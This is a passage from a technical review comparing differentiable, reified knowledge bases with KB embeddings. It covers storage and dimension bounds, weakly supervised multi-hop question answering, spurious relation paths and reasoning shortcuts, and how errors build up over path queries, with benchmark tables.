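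Sparse storage works because absent triples count as zero, but a model that predicts missing facts gives almost every possible triple a nonzero score. For FB15k-237, with about 14,500 entities and 237 relations, a full table would hold 50 billion scores and take 200 GB. *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries* (Fei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing this table by keeping only the embeddings and computing scores when they are needed. It also restricts the search to the most promising entities, up to 4,000 on FB15k-237. A correct answer outside the restricted set gets a score of zero.

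### Numbers learned

Cohen and colleagues write that embedded KBs are "much larger" than a reified KB and have many more learned parameters. Size and number of learned parameters are separate measures, because a reified KB stores millions of numbers that are not learned. The learned parameters are instead in the maps that turn a question into relation weights.

For MetaQA, those maps are small. The model represents a question as the average of its words' 128-number vectors, and a linear map for each hop turns that average into weights for 9 relations. Each map has 128 × 9 = 1,152 learned values, so three hops need 3,456, not counting the pretrained word vectors. An embedding table with 64 numbers for each of the KB's 43,230 entities has 2.8 million. On the Freebase subset, the maps need about 79,000 values if each relation belongs to only one map, while a table with 64 numbers per entity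 needs 828 million.

The gap is narrower on NELL-995, where the model has to predict missing facts by learning which relation paths can stand in for a missing link. With 75,492 entities, 200-dimensional embeddings have about 15.1 million learned values. Cohen and colleagues tried up to three paths of up to six hops, which makes at most 18 maps. If each of the 200 relations that a query can name also has a vector of 200 numbers, each map has 200 × 200 = 40,000 values. The total, including the relation vectors, is then 760,000, about a twentieth of the size of the embedding table.

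The number of learned parameters in each symbolic method does not depend on the number of entities. If the number of entities in a KB doubles and the relations stay the same, the entity embedding table doubles in size, while the symbolic methods' learned maps stay the same size.

### Numbers stored

The claim about size is less general. A reified KB keeps six integers and three weights per triple, or 9 numbers. An embedding table keeps d numbers per entity, where d is the dimension. The table is therefore larger only if

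d > 9 × triples ÷ entities

The break-even dimension is low when a KB has few facts per entity. The table below applies the formula to the KBs above and to three biomedical ones (openbiolink, Hetionet and ogbl-biokg). The counts in the last four rows come from *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2025).

| KB | Entities | Triples | Break-even dimension |
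|---|---|---|---|
| NELL-995 | 75,492 | 154,213 | 18 |
| Freebase subset | 12,942,798 | 43,724,175 | 30 |
| MetaQA | 43,230 | 196,453 | 41 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 310,116 | 192 |
| openbiolink | 180,992 | 4,559,267 | 227 |
| Hetionet | 45,158 | 2,250,197 | 448 |
| ogbl-biokg | 93,773 | 5,088,434 | 488 |

At 200 dimensions, the entity table for NELL-995 is 11 times the size of the reified KB, while the one for ogbl-biokg is less than half the size. The entity table is thus "much larger" for the three KBs that Cohen and colleagues tested, but not for dense KBs at moderate dimensions. The reified KB also stores more than it needs to, because 3 of the 9 numbers per triple only repeat the triple's own number and another 3 are weights that all equal 1. Storing just the subject, relation and object would divide every break-even dimension by three.

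In the paper by Cohen and colleagues, a key-value memory holding the Freebase subset takes up 67 GB. It has one slot per triple. The slot's key joins the embeddings of the relation and the subject, and its value is the embedding of the object. To take a hop, the network compares a query vector with every key and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best.

The 67 GB figure is consistent with storing three 64-number vectors per triple at 8 bytes a number (43.7 million × 3 × 64 × 8 bytes). At the more usual 4 bytes, it would be 34 GB. The reified KB takes about 1.6 GB at 4 bytes a number, and a table with one 64-number vector per entity takes 3.3 GB, about twice as much. Most of the 67 GB, which is about 40 times the size of the reified KB, therefore comes from copying an entity's vector into every triple that mentions it.

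The copies also limited the key-value memory on the grid. It matched the reified KB's speed with four relations but was about 7 times slower with 50 relations and 10,000 entities. It ran out of memory above 200,000 entities, while the reified KB could handle ten times as many. Cohen and colleagues timed an untrained key-value memory, so they did not measure how accurately a trained one would reproduce the KB.

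### Can short vectors represent every answer set?

A small embedding table is useful for exact lookup only if its vectors can separate right answers from wrong ones. Sun and colleagues suspect that embeddings that generalize well cannot hold all the facts of a large KB unless they are "impractically large". Work on document search has since studied how many dimensions vectors need so that, for every possible set of k documents, some query vector ranks exactly that set on top. The same mathematics applies to entities and answer sets.

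Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a lower bound for vectors of length 1. They require the lowest-scoring member of each set to beat the highest-scoring outsider by at least 2γ. With n entities, the dimension must then satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) ÷ ln(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. Two different sets need query vectors at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors do not overlap. All these balls lie inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. For γ = 0.1 and a million entities, sets of 10 need at least 52 dimensions and sets of 100 need at least 425.

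Weller and colleagues also let an optimizer place the vectors freely, without a language model, and tested all pairs of documents (k = 2). For 100 documents, the vectors needed more than 18 dimensions, although the bound is 4. They fitted a cubic curve to such results and estimated that the limit for 1,024 dimensions is about 4 million documents. They concluded that even the largest embeddings in use could not represent every combination at the scale of the web.

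Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, reply that 2k dimensions are enough for any number of entities if right answers only have to score higher than wrong ones by any margin. Their construction places the entities along a curve. For pairs, it gives the entity at position t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). In the film KB, let Tarantino, Pulp Fiction, Jackie Brown, Travolta and Jackson have positions 1 to 5. The query for the two films comes from the polynomial (t − 2)²(t − 3)², which is zero at the films and positive everywhere else. Reversing its signs and dropping the constant gives the query vector (60, −37, 10, −1). Both films score 36, Tarantino and Travolta score 32, and Jackson scores 0. The same method works for every other pair.

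Wang and colleagues list limited numerical precision as an open issue. With MetaQA's 43,230 entities at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, the largest values of t⁴ exceed 10¹⁸, but a right and a wrong answer can differ by as little as 1. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep 7 or 16 significant digits, too few to represent that difference.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) reconciles the two results. For a construction of this kind with 2k + 1 dimensions, the guaranteed margin shrinks as (2n)⁻²ᵏ, which is around 10⁻²⁰ for pairs of MetaQA entities. A number of dimensions proportional to k ln(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient to get close to the best margin possible in any dimension. This number grows slowly with the size of the KB, rising by only 60% for sets of 10 when the KB goes from a million entities to a billion.

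In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues show that the largest possible margin between right and wrong answers shrinks as answer sets grow. When the KB is much larger than the answer set, the margin cannot exceed about 1/√k, where k is the number of answers, or about 0.1 for sets of 100. The figure of 425 dimensions is based on a margin of 0.2, which no number of dimensions can provide for sets of that size, so it does not show that 425 or any other number would be enough.

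The cubic curve also seems to reflect the optimizer's behavior more than the limits of the geometry. Wang and colleagues exceeded it even with a more restricted setup, in which the query vector had to be the average of its answers' vectors. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different loss function succeeded in much smaller dimensions than the one used to produce the curve. For small answer sets, then, the number of entities is not a serious obstacle, though training a network to find suitable vectors may still be.

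### Rank limits in KB embeddings

KBs also contain large answer sets. In FB15k-237, one subject-relation pair has 4,364 objects if inverse relations are included. However, an embedding has to represent only the sets that occur in the KB, not every possible set.

Badreddine and colleagues study embedding models that score a triple by the dot product of two vectors, one for the subject and relation together and one for the object. These models include ComplEx and most neural models but not TransE, which scores by distance. If the vectors have one dimension, each object is a single number, and each query multiplies these numbers by a single factor. Changing the query can only keep or reverse the objects' order, so three objects have two possible rankings instead of six. In general, if the vectors have d dimensions, the table of scores for all queries and objects has a rank of at most d, so every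 row is a weighted sum of the same d vectors. Guaranteeing every possible ranking of Nₑ entities takes at least Nₑ − 1 dimensions. The k-hot vector has one dimension per entity, so it avoids this limit.

A particular KB can need far fewer dimensions. The exact minimum for separating its true triples from its false ones is hard to compute, but a polynomial like the one for the two films guarantees that 2c + 1 dimensions are enough, where c is the largest number of objects for any subject-relation pair. For FB15k-237 this is 8,729. Placing objects that often share a query next to each other lets one bump of the polynomial cover several of them, which lowers the number to 1,185. The same method gives 6,051 for ogbl-biokg. Typical models use 200 to 1,000 dimensions. Badreddine and colleagues caution that gradient descent may not find such a precise arrangement even when it exists.

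Replacing the output layer with a weighted average of four softmaxes lifts the rank limit without lengthening the vectors, which makes it possible to test whether the limit matters. At 1,000 dimensions, this change made little difference on FB15k-237. On ogbl-biokg, it raised the mean reciprocal rank of DistMult, a simple dot-product model, from 0.801 to 0.837 with 9% more parameters. It also improved results on Hetionet and openbiolink. The limit therefore seems to affect predictions mainly in large, dense KBs, which are also the KBs whose embedding tables can be smaller than a reified KB.

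That saving may disappear if the answers must be exact. For FB15k-237, the object vectors alone take 17.2 million numbers at 1,185 dimensions, against 2.8 million for the reified KB. For ogbl-biokg, they take 567 million at 6,051 dimensions, against 46 million. Both dimension counts come from upper bounds, so fewer dimensions might be enough, but nobody has shown how few.

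## Learning which relations to follow from answers alone

Relation-set following returns the right entities if it has the right relation weights. A small network computes those weights from the question. Cohen and colleagues trained this network on questions and their answers, without showing it which relations to follow.

### One training step

In the five-entity film KB, the question "Which films did Tarantino direct?" has two known answers, Pulp Fiction and Jackie Brown. The program encodes the question as a vector, and a linear map turns that vector into a weight for each relation. Before training, these weights carry no information, so in this example *directed*, *wrote* and *stars* all get 0.5. Two of these relations lead from Tarantino to Pulp Fiction, which gets a weight of 1.0, and one leads to Jackie Brown, which gets 0.5. The program then applies a softmax to the entity weights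 and compares the resulting shares with a target that divides 1 equally among the known answers.

| | Tarantino | Pulp Fiction | Jackie Brown | Travolta | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after the hop | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share (softmax) | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.14 | −0.13 | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The loss is the cross-entropy, here the average of −ln(share) over the two answers, which is 1.25. Its slope for each entity is the entity's share minus its target. A negative slope means raising the entity's weight would lower the loss.

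The program computes a relation's slope by adding up the slopes of the entities that the relation reaches. *Directed* reaches both films and gets −0.41. *Wrote* reaches only Pulp Fiction and gets −0.13, and *stars* gets 0 because no *stars* triple begins with Tarantino. A step of size 1 raises *directed* to 0.91 and *wrote* to 0.63, and the loss falls to 1.09. Later steps push *wrote* back towards zero, because any weight on it raises Pulp Fiction's score above Jackie Brown's, and the target gives them equal shares. In a real model the step adjusts the linear map, so it also changes the weights for other questions with similar words.

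For a question with several hops, each hop t has its own linear map fᵗ:

**r**ᵗ = fᵗ(q),  **x**ᵗ = follow(**x**ᵗ⁻¹, **r**ᵗ)

The softmax and the comparison come only after the last hop. The gradient passes back through every later hop to reach the earlier maps.

### The 2020 models and their scores

Cohen and colleagues used this model for MetaQA, a set of more than 400,000 film questions generated from dozens of templates. Each question comes with its seed entity, where the chain starts, and its number of hops, so the model only has to choose relations.

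WebQuestionsSP is harder. It has 4,737 questions in natural English, about 3,100 of them for training, and the model must choose among 616 Freebase relations without knowing the number of hops. Freebase also has nodes for events that involve more than two things. A film release, for example, is a node with links to the film, the date and the place. Event nodes never link to each other, and every two-hop question in the set passes through one. The model therefore predicts three sets of relations, from entity to entity (EE), from entity to event (EV) and from event to entity (VE), and adds the results of the one-hop and two-hop routes:

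answer = follow(**x**, **r**_EE) + follow(follow(**x**, **r**_EV), **r**_VE)

In 2020 the Hits@1 scores were:

| System | MetaQA, 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | WebQuestionsSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value memory | 95.8 | 25.1 | 10.1 | 46.7 |
| Reified KB | 96.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| Reified KB, seed entity masked | – | 95.4 | 79.7 | – |
| GRAFT-Net | 97.0 | 94.8 | 77.2 | 67.8 |
| PullNet | 97.0 | 99.9 | 91.4 | 68.1 |

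Cohen and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple rather than aiming for the best score. They also tested MINERVA, which uses reinforcement learning to walk from entity to entity, and it scored 41.7 on the three-hop questions. MINERVA trains towards a single answer, whereas the softmax target covers the whole answer set.

The masked row shows that much of the loss at two hops comes from ranking the question's own entity first. For example, one MetaQA question asks who co-starred with Robert Downey Jr. The path leads from Downey to his films and then to their casts, which all include Downey. No co-star can be reached by more paths than he can, so he tends to rank first. Hits@1 then counts the question as a failure, even if all the real co-stars rank directly behind him.

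Masking removes the seed entity from the predictions after the second hop. It cut the two-hop error rate by about three quarters, from 18.9% to 4.6%, and the three-hop rate by about a quarter, from 27.7% to 20.3%. Both runs used the same stored triples and matrix operation, but the model without masking had no way to express "other than Downey".

### Later models on the same operation

A year later, *TransferNet* (Shi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reached 100% on MetaQA's two-hop and three-hop questions. It weights the question's words differently at each hop, so "directed by" can dominate one hop and "starred" the next, whereas the reified KB model uses the same average of word vectors for every hop. TransferNet also predicts the number of hops and mixes the results of one, two and three hops accordingly.

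TransferNet also limits the effect of path counts. After each hop, it divides any weight above 1 by its own value, which makes it exactly 1. The training program treats the divisor as a constant, so a gradient still passes through. Without this truncation, the average score over all MetaQA questions fell from 99.4 to 94.7.

TransferNet stayed at 97.5% on MetaQA's one-hop questions, and Shi and colleagues traced the errors to ambiguous names. For example, the KB has two films called The Last of the Mohicans. TransferNet returned the casts of both, but the dataset lists only the 1920 film's cast as correct. The model did as well with a tenth of the training questions as with all of them. MetaQA with its full KB is therefore no longer a useful test of whether a model can find the right relations.

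TransferNet can also follow sentences instead of named relations, but this brings back ambiguity. The phrase "was published in" links Harry Potter to both the United Kingdom and 1997, so a question about where it was published gets both answers. Shi and colleagues added a mask that scores every entity from the question alone, and removing it lowered the average score on this version from 95.8 to 62.1. Because the mask has an output for each entity, it has about 44 million learned values at their settings, so the model no longer has the small parameter count of the purely symbolic model.

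On WebQuestionsSP, TransferNet scored 71.4. *Expanding End-to-End Question Answering on Differentiable Knowledge Graphs with Intersection* (Sen, Saffari and Oliya, 2021), from Amazon, describes a baseline that keeps the three matrices of the reified KB but replaces the averaged word vectors with RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The baseline also lets the network choose the number of hops and changes the loss to a separate yes-or-no comparison for every entity. It scored 69.6, against 52.7 for the 2020 model. The comparison is not exact because the baseline used a smaller subset of Freebase, but it suggests that most of the 2020 model's gap to PullNet came from reading the question rather than following relations.

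The model's main addition is intersection, which handles questions that name two entities. To answer "Who does Michael Keaton play in Cars?", the model follows one path from Keaton to all the characters he has played and another from Cars to all its characters. Each path gives a character a weight, and the model keeps the smaller of the two. Multiplying them instead would shrink the result, turning two weights of 0.5 into 0.25.

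| Hits@1 | Baseline | With intersection |
|---|---|---|
| WebQuestionsSP, all questions | 69.6 | 73.3 |
| One entity | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| More than one entity | 56.3 | 70.6 |
| ComplexWebQuestions, all questions | 39.8 | 48.7 |
| One entity | 43.1 | 42.7 |
| More than one entity | 36.8 | 55.8 |

The whole gain comes from questions with several entities. The method can still give wrong answers because it intersects sets of characters, not the event nodes that link an actor to a role in a particular film. If an actor once played a character whom someone else plays in the film the question asks about, that character appears in both the actor's set and the film's set.

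All these models receive the question's entities from the dataset. Oliya, Saffari and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Entity Resolution and Question Answering Using Differentiable Knowledge Graphs*, trained a model to find the entities itself, with only answers as training labels. It scores every stretch of words in the question, looks up entities with a matching name, and compares each candidate's facts, such as "occupation: baseball player", with the question's wording. The starting vector then holds a weight for each candidate instead of a single 1.

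Oliya and colleagues tested the model on questions that Wikidata can answer, so the scores are not comparable with those on Freebase. On WebQuestionsSP, Hits@1 was 52.4 when the model received the correct entities, 48.2 when it received only the words that name them, and 45.0 when it received only the question. Finding those words is hard in a question such as "Who directed the film Gone with the Wind?" because "the film", "the wind" and "wind" are also film titles, and each of those films has a *director* relation to follow. They found that the loss from following that relation was too weak a signal to separate the titles.

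### Right answers from wrong paths

The same weakness affects the choice of relations. Sen and colleagues noticed that their baseline sometimes answered two-entity questions correctly while ignoring one of the entities. For "Who played Jacob Black in Twilight?", it could go straight from Jacob Black to Taylor Lautner, the only actor to have played him. This shortcut fails for Batman, whom several actors have played.

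In the film KB, where *wrote* can lead to the same answers as *directed*, the loss that Cohen and colleagues used can be lower for the wrong path. For "Who acted in films that Tarantino directed?", the path *wrote*, *stars* reaches each actor once, so as its weight grows, the two actors' shares approach 0.5 and the loss approaches ln 2, or 0.69, the lowest value possible. The correct path reaches Jackson through two films and Travolta through one, so it always gives Jackson the larger share, and its loss cannot fall below 1.05. Gradient descent on this question alone therefore moves all the weight to *wrote*. Truncation, as in TransferNet, gives both actors a weight of 1 on either path. This makes the loss the same for both paths, so training on this question still cannot identify the correct one.

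If the two paths also gave the same answers to the test questions, no test on the same KB would reveal the mistake. It could go unnoticed until an editor added True Romance and the model listed that film's cast too. Sen and colleagues see an advantage in differentiable KBs because, unlike embeddings, they don't need retraining when entities are added, but this advantage depends on the model having learned the intended path.

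Researchers who train programs to translate questions into queries call such a path a spurious program. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, define it as a program with the wrong meaning but the correct result, and call the problem longstanding. Ren, Dai and colleagues, in *Latent Execution-Guided Reasoning for Multi-Hop Question Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, store the three best-ranked query trees for each question during training and accept that some may be spurious. They rely on a finding that neural networks fit correct labels more easily than wrong ones. That is reasonable if the wrong queries differ from question to question, but less so for *wrote* and *directed*, where the same wrong query recurs because many directors write their own films.

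### Reasoning shortcuts

The problem can arise wherever a network feeds a fixed reasoning step and training checks only the final output. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies it in systems that recognize concepts in an image and apply given rules to them. In the paper's example, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops correctly every time. But if the same network is used in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive into pedestrians.

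A reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Under simplifying assumptions, one can count the mappings from true concepts to learned ones that leave all the training labels correct. One of these is the intended mapping, and the rest are shortcuts.

Their experiments do not involve KBs, but the definition applies to them if relations replace concepts and stored triples replace rules. Counting is then often practical. For example, MetaQA's 9 relations allow only 729 three-hop paths, so a program could run all of them and list those that return the right answers to every training question with a given wording. If the list has more than one path, the answers alone do not determine which path is meant.

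More data of the same kind may not help. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to recognize two handwritten digits using only their sum as the label, with every possible pair of digits in the training data. Of the networks that fitted the data almost perfectly, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the system. The rate fell to zero when the network had to process each digit separately. A later survey, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), describes a more general result by He and Li from the same year. If more than one assignment of concepts satisfies the constraints, labels alone cannot identify the true one, even with infinite data.

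### Tested remedies

The 2023 study also tested several remedies on a harder version of the digit task. Each training pair contained either two even digits or two odd digits, and the training set covered 16 of the 100 possible pairs. A network can then classify a 4 as a 5 and an 8 as a 7 and still get the sum 12. Even with separate processing, three systems scored 85 to 99 on the sums but almost zero on the digits. The table gives the digit scores as F1 values, where 100 is perfect.

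| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| Both, plus reconstruction | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The entropy penalty pushes the network to use all the concepts about equally often. It did little alone, and the one system it helped lost 16 points on the sums. Applied to relations, the penalty could stop a network from using *wrote* for both "directed by" and "written by", but it would not stop the network from swapping the two relations. Reconstruction, which requires the network to rebuild its input from the concepts, doesn't prevent swaps either. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) also concludes that a reconstruction term may not be enough to rule out every shortcut.

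Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. In question answering, this means giving the network the correct relation path for some questions, which brings back some of the annotation that training on answers was meant to avoid. On a driving dataset with 21 concepts, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its score for choosing the right action fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The entropy penalty alone raised the concept score to 48.1 and the action score to 72.1. A developer who chose the model with the highest action score would therefore miss the one with the highest concept score.

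Another approach is to train the network to give more than one answer about the same input. Suppose it is given a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It could misread the first pair as 3 and 6 and the second as 1 and 4, and still get both sums right. If it must also give the products, 20 and 6, those misreadings produce wrong answers, although swapping the 4 and the 5 would still produce correct ones. In the 2023 experiments, training on sums alone gave digit scores of about zero. Training on products alone gave 38 to 78, and training on both gave 98 to 99.8 in all three systems.

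Work on translating sentences into programs uses the same idea. *Weakly-supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples* (2017) tests each candidate program on four images paired with the same sentence. The correct result for each image is true or false, so the chance of getting all four right by luck is 1 in 16, compared with 1 in 2 for a single image. *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (2021) instead encourages the parser to produce programs with similar parts for related sentences. Lee and colleagues run the candidate programs on various inputs and discard programs whose results differ sharply from the majority, which improved existing parsers on two benchmarks.

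These methods work best when wrong programs reach correct answers by chance, independently of one another. *Wrote* and *directed* agree systematically, so more questions about directors who write all their own films would not help. A single question about a director who also wrote a film that someone else directed could distinguish the two relations. A majority vote could even remove the correct path if most of the surviving candidates shared the same mistake.

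If the available data fit more than one solution, a system can at least flag the uncertainty. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a method called bears, which trains 5 to 10 concept networks and pushes them toward different solutions. The networks tend to agree on concepts that the labels determine and disagree on the others. For the Tarantino question, one network might learn *directed* and another *wrote*, and a person could then label just that relation.

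*NeuroSymActive* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds requests of this kind into a differentiable question-answering system. The system requests human input on the number of hops, the relevance of a relation or the validity of a path when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. These requests can catch errors only where the system is uncertain, and the survey finds that neurosymbolic systems tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned wrongly. For example, a single network that has put all its weight on *wrote* would have too little uncertainty to trigger a request.

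## Chains of several hops: how errors build up

Once a network has chosen the right relation path, relation-set following reaches the right entities however long the path is, because Claim 1 holds for every hop. This isn't guaranteed with a KB embedding, because each hop ends near the right entities rather than exactly on them. The next hop starts from that inexact position, so errors can build up.

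### How small misses add up

Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, worked out how to follow a whole relation path inside a KB embedding. They start from k-hot vectors and one matrix per relation, then make the vectors much shorter and learn their values. In the resulting bilinear model, a hop multiplies the current vector by a small learned matrix. In TransE, where a relation is a shift, a path adds up its shifts:

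score = −‖**h** + **r**₁ + **r**₂ + … − **t**‖²

The usual training on single facts stops moving a prediction closer to the right entity once that entity's score exceeds the wrong one's by the margin, here 1.

An example on a line shows what can go wrong. Suppose *parent* is a shift of 2, and a child is at 0, her mother at 2.3, her grandmother at 4.6, her great-grandmother at 6.9 and a stranger at 5.5. Every single hop misses by 0.3. From the grandmother, for instance, the shift leads to 6.6, which is 0.3 from the great-grandmother and 1.1 from the stranger. The squared distances are 0.09 and 1.21, which differ by more than 1, so the loss is zero, as it is for the other two facts.

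Three hops from the child lead to 6.0, which is 0.9 from the great-grandmother but only 0.5 from the stranger, so the stranger ranks first. A shift of 2.3 would fit every fact exactly, but training has already stopped.

In TransE, the error at the end of a path is exactly the sum of the errors at each hop. The total grows in proportion to the number of hops when the errors point in the same direction, while errors in random directions partly cancel. In the bilinear model, each later matrix also multiplies the earlier errors and can enlarge them.

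Guu and colleagues measured the effect on a Freebase subset with 75,043 entities and on WordNet, a database of word meanings. They trained each model on single facts alone, then again with millions of random paths added. Their deduction test used unseen path queries of two or more hops whose individual facts were all in the training data. The score is the mean quantile, the average percentage of wrong candidates that rank below a right answer. Random ranking would score about 50.

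| Model | Freebase, single facts | Freebase, paths | WordNet, single facts | WordNet, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 49.3 | 82.1 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| Bilinear, diagonal matrices | 49.3 | 84.5 | 56.3 | 98.5 |
| TransE | 85.3 | 87.5 | 92.6 | 99.0 |

On Freebase, the bilinear model trained on single facts did no better than chance when chaining links. It had still learned a good deal about individual links, since it scored 85.3 on single facts it had never seen.

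Part of this failure may come from following relations backwards. Most triples in the Freebase subset lead from a person to a property, so longer paths have to turn back, for example from a nationality to everyone who has it. Guu and colleagues gave reversed relations their own parameters only when training on paths. TransE doesn't need them, because it represents a relation as a shift and can reverse it by changing the sign. This may help explain its much higher score after training on single facts.

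The embeddings still made errors after path training. TransE's score of 87.5 means that, on average, one in eight wrong candidates ranked above a right answer. By Claim 1, relation-set following would score 100 on the same paths. The amount of error also depends on the KB, since the bilinear model scored 96.9 on WordNet without path training.

To reduce the leftover distance directly, Guu and colleagues added the squared distance between the predicted vector and the correct entity's vector to the loss, with weights from 0.001 to 100. No weight improved the models trained on single facts, whether they were tested on paths or on single facts. One possible reason is that many relations have several correct objects, and one predicted vector cannot match them all.

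Path training compares right and wrong entities at the end of a whole path, so the vector after each hop has to keep the information that later hops need. Guu and colleagues followed one query from Tad Lincoln to his parents, their birthplaces, everyone born there and those people's professions. After path training, the rankings deteriorated much less from hop to hop.

### Query embeddings on entailed answers

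Later methods embed whole queries, including those that combine several conditions. GQE (graph query embedding, 2018) computes one vector for a query and ranks entities by the angle between their vectors and the query's. Query2Box (2020) computes a box with sides parallel to the axes and ranks entities by how close they are to the box. If a query contains a union, Query2Box rewrites the query so that the union comes last and gives each branch its own box.

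A box can contain many answers without reducing them to one point, but it also contains everything between them. If two Tarantino films are at (1, 1) and (4, 3), any box that contains both also contains a film at (2, 2), even if someone else directed it.

Speed is one argument for such methods. Luus, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering*, point out that the time needed to search path by path grows exponentially with the number of hops, whereas an embedding needs one calculation per hop. However, Yin, Wang and Song (2023), in *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors*, show that the queries in the usual benchmarks don't require an exponential search. On a complete KB, the time needed to answer them exactly grows linearly with the number of terms in the query and at most quadratically with the number of entities that a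 relation involves. Relation-set following also avoids exponential growth, because it carries one set of entities from hop to hop instead of a list of paths.

Sun and colleagues tested whether query embeddings find the answers that a database would return. They trained each system on the full KB, so the stored triples entailed every answer, and then asked new queries of nine types. The FB15k-237 test set had about 23,000 one-hop queries and 5,000 queries of each other type.

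Their own system, EmQL, looks up embedded triples and carries a count-min sketch, a compact record of each set's members. Luus and colleagues reported the same test for GQE and two newer query embeddings, BetaE and LogicE. BetaE represents a query with probability distributions. LogicE uses truth values between 0 and 1 for unnamed properties and combines them using fuzzy logic. All scores are Hits@3, and all rows except the last two are for FB15k-237.

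| Query type | GQE | Query2Box | Query2Box, larger vectors | BetaE | LogicE | EmQL without sketch | EmQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 56.4 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 77.9 | 81.5 | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| Two hops | 30.1 | 34.3 | 30.1 | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.7 | 99.5 |
| Three hops | 24.5 | 28.1 | 26.1 | 44.5 | 46.0 | 39.9 | 94.7 |
| Intersection of two sets | 35.9 | 44.7 | 34.8 | 59.0 | 58.1 | 62.9 | 92.2 |
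| Intersection of three sets | 51.2 | 62.1 | 55.2 | 67.8 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 88.8 |
| Intersection, then a hop | 13.0 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 23.5 | 28.5 | 51.9 | 91.5 |
| Two-hop set intersected with one-hop set | 25.1 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 42.2 | 44.0 | 54.7 | 93.0 |
| Union of two sets | 25.8 | 40.5 | 32.8 | 63.7 | 66.6 | 53.8 | 94.7 |
| Union, then a hop | 22.0 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 35.1 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 93.7 |
| Average | 31.6 | 36.2 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 54.1 | 57.4 | 94.2 |
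| FB15k average | 43.7 | 43.7 | 38.3 | 60.6 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 91.4 |
| NELL995 average | 49.8 | 51.1 | 43.7 | 80.2 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 98.8 |

Even on one-hop queries, where the answer is the object of a stored triple, Query2Box did not rank a correct answer in its top three in 41.5% of cases. Cascading errors can't explain this, because a one-hop query has no earlier hop.

If each hop succeeded independently at the one-hop rate, two hops would succeed at that rate squared and three at that rate cubed. The table compares this simple model of the decline over longer paths with Query2Box's scores.

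| KB | One hop | Two hops, predicted | Two hops, measured | Three hops, predicted | Three hops, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | 58.5 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 20.0 | 28.1 |
| FB15k | 68.0 | 46.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 32.7 |
| NELL995 | 83.9 | 70.4 | 57.7 | 59.1 | 47.8 |

The near-perfect match at two hops on FB15k-237 looks like a coincidence, since the prediction is well off on the other two KBs. Multiplication is only a rough guide for several reasons. Query2Box passes on a box instead of choosing an entity at each hop, so a hop can be partly right. Several paths can lead to the same answer, which makes a mistake on one harmless. The one-hop, two-hop and three-hop scores also come from different queries, and Query2Box had trained on all three lengths.

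EmQL without its sketch, which trained only on single hops and intersections, scored 89.3% at one hop. Multiplying that rate once for each hop predicts 79.7% at two hops and 71.2% at three, but it scored only 55.7% and 39.9%. This fits the finding of Guu and colleagues that training on single facts leaves errors that build up over a path.

Sun and colleagues raised the dimension of Query2Box's vectors from 400 to 2,000, the most their GPUs could hold, and its average score fell on all three KBs. Query2Box may still have lacked capacity, because they had tuned it for 400 dimensions and a larger model can be harder to train. But LogicE, with 800 numbers per entity, scored 81.5 at one hop, so vectors of moderate length can store the triples much better than Query2Box did.

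The sketch accounts for most of EmQL's lead. Without it, EmQL's average on FB15k-237 drops from 94.2 to 57.4, close to LogicE's. The errors also affect question answering, where they add noise to training. When Sun and colleagues removed the sketch from a system that answers questions about films, its Hits@1 on MetaQA's three-hop questions fell from 99.1 to 60.9.

### What still goes wrong on stored triples

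Even when a system computes each hop exactly, it can choose the wrong relations, and small uncertainties about each relation can add up to a wrong answer. For example, in the grid KB from the speed tests, which has four compass relations, the right path might start in the bottom row and repeat *north*, while the network might give *north* a weight of 0.7 and the other three relations 0.1 each at every hop.

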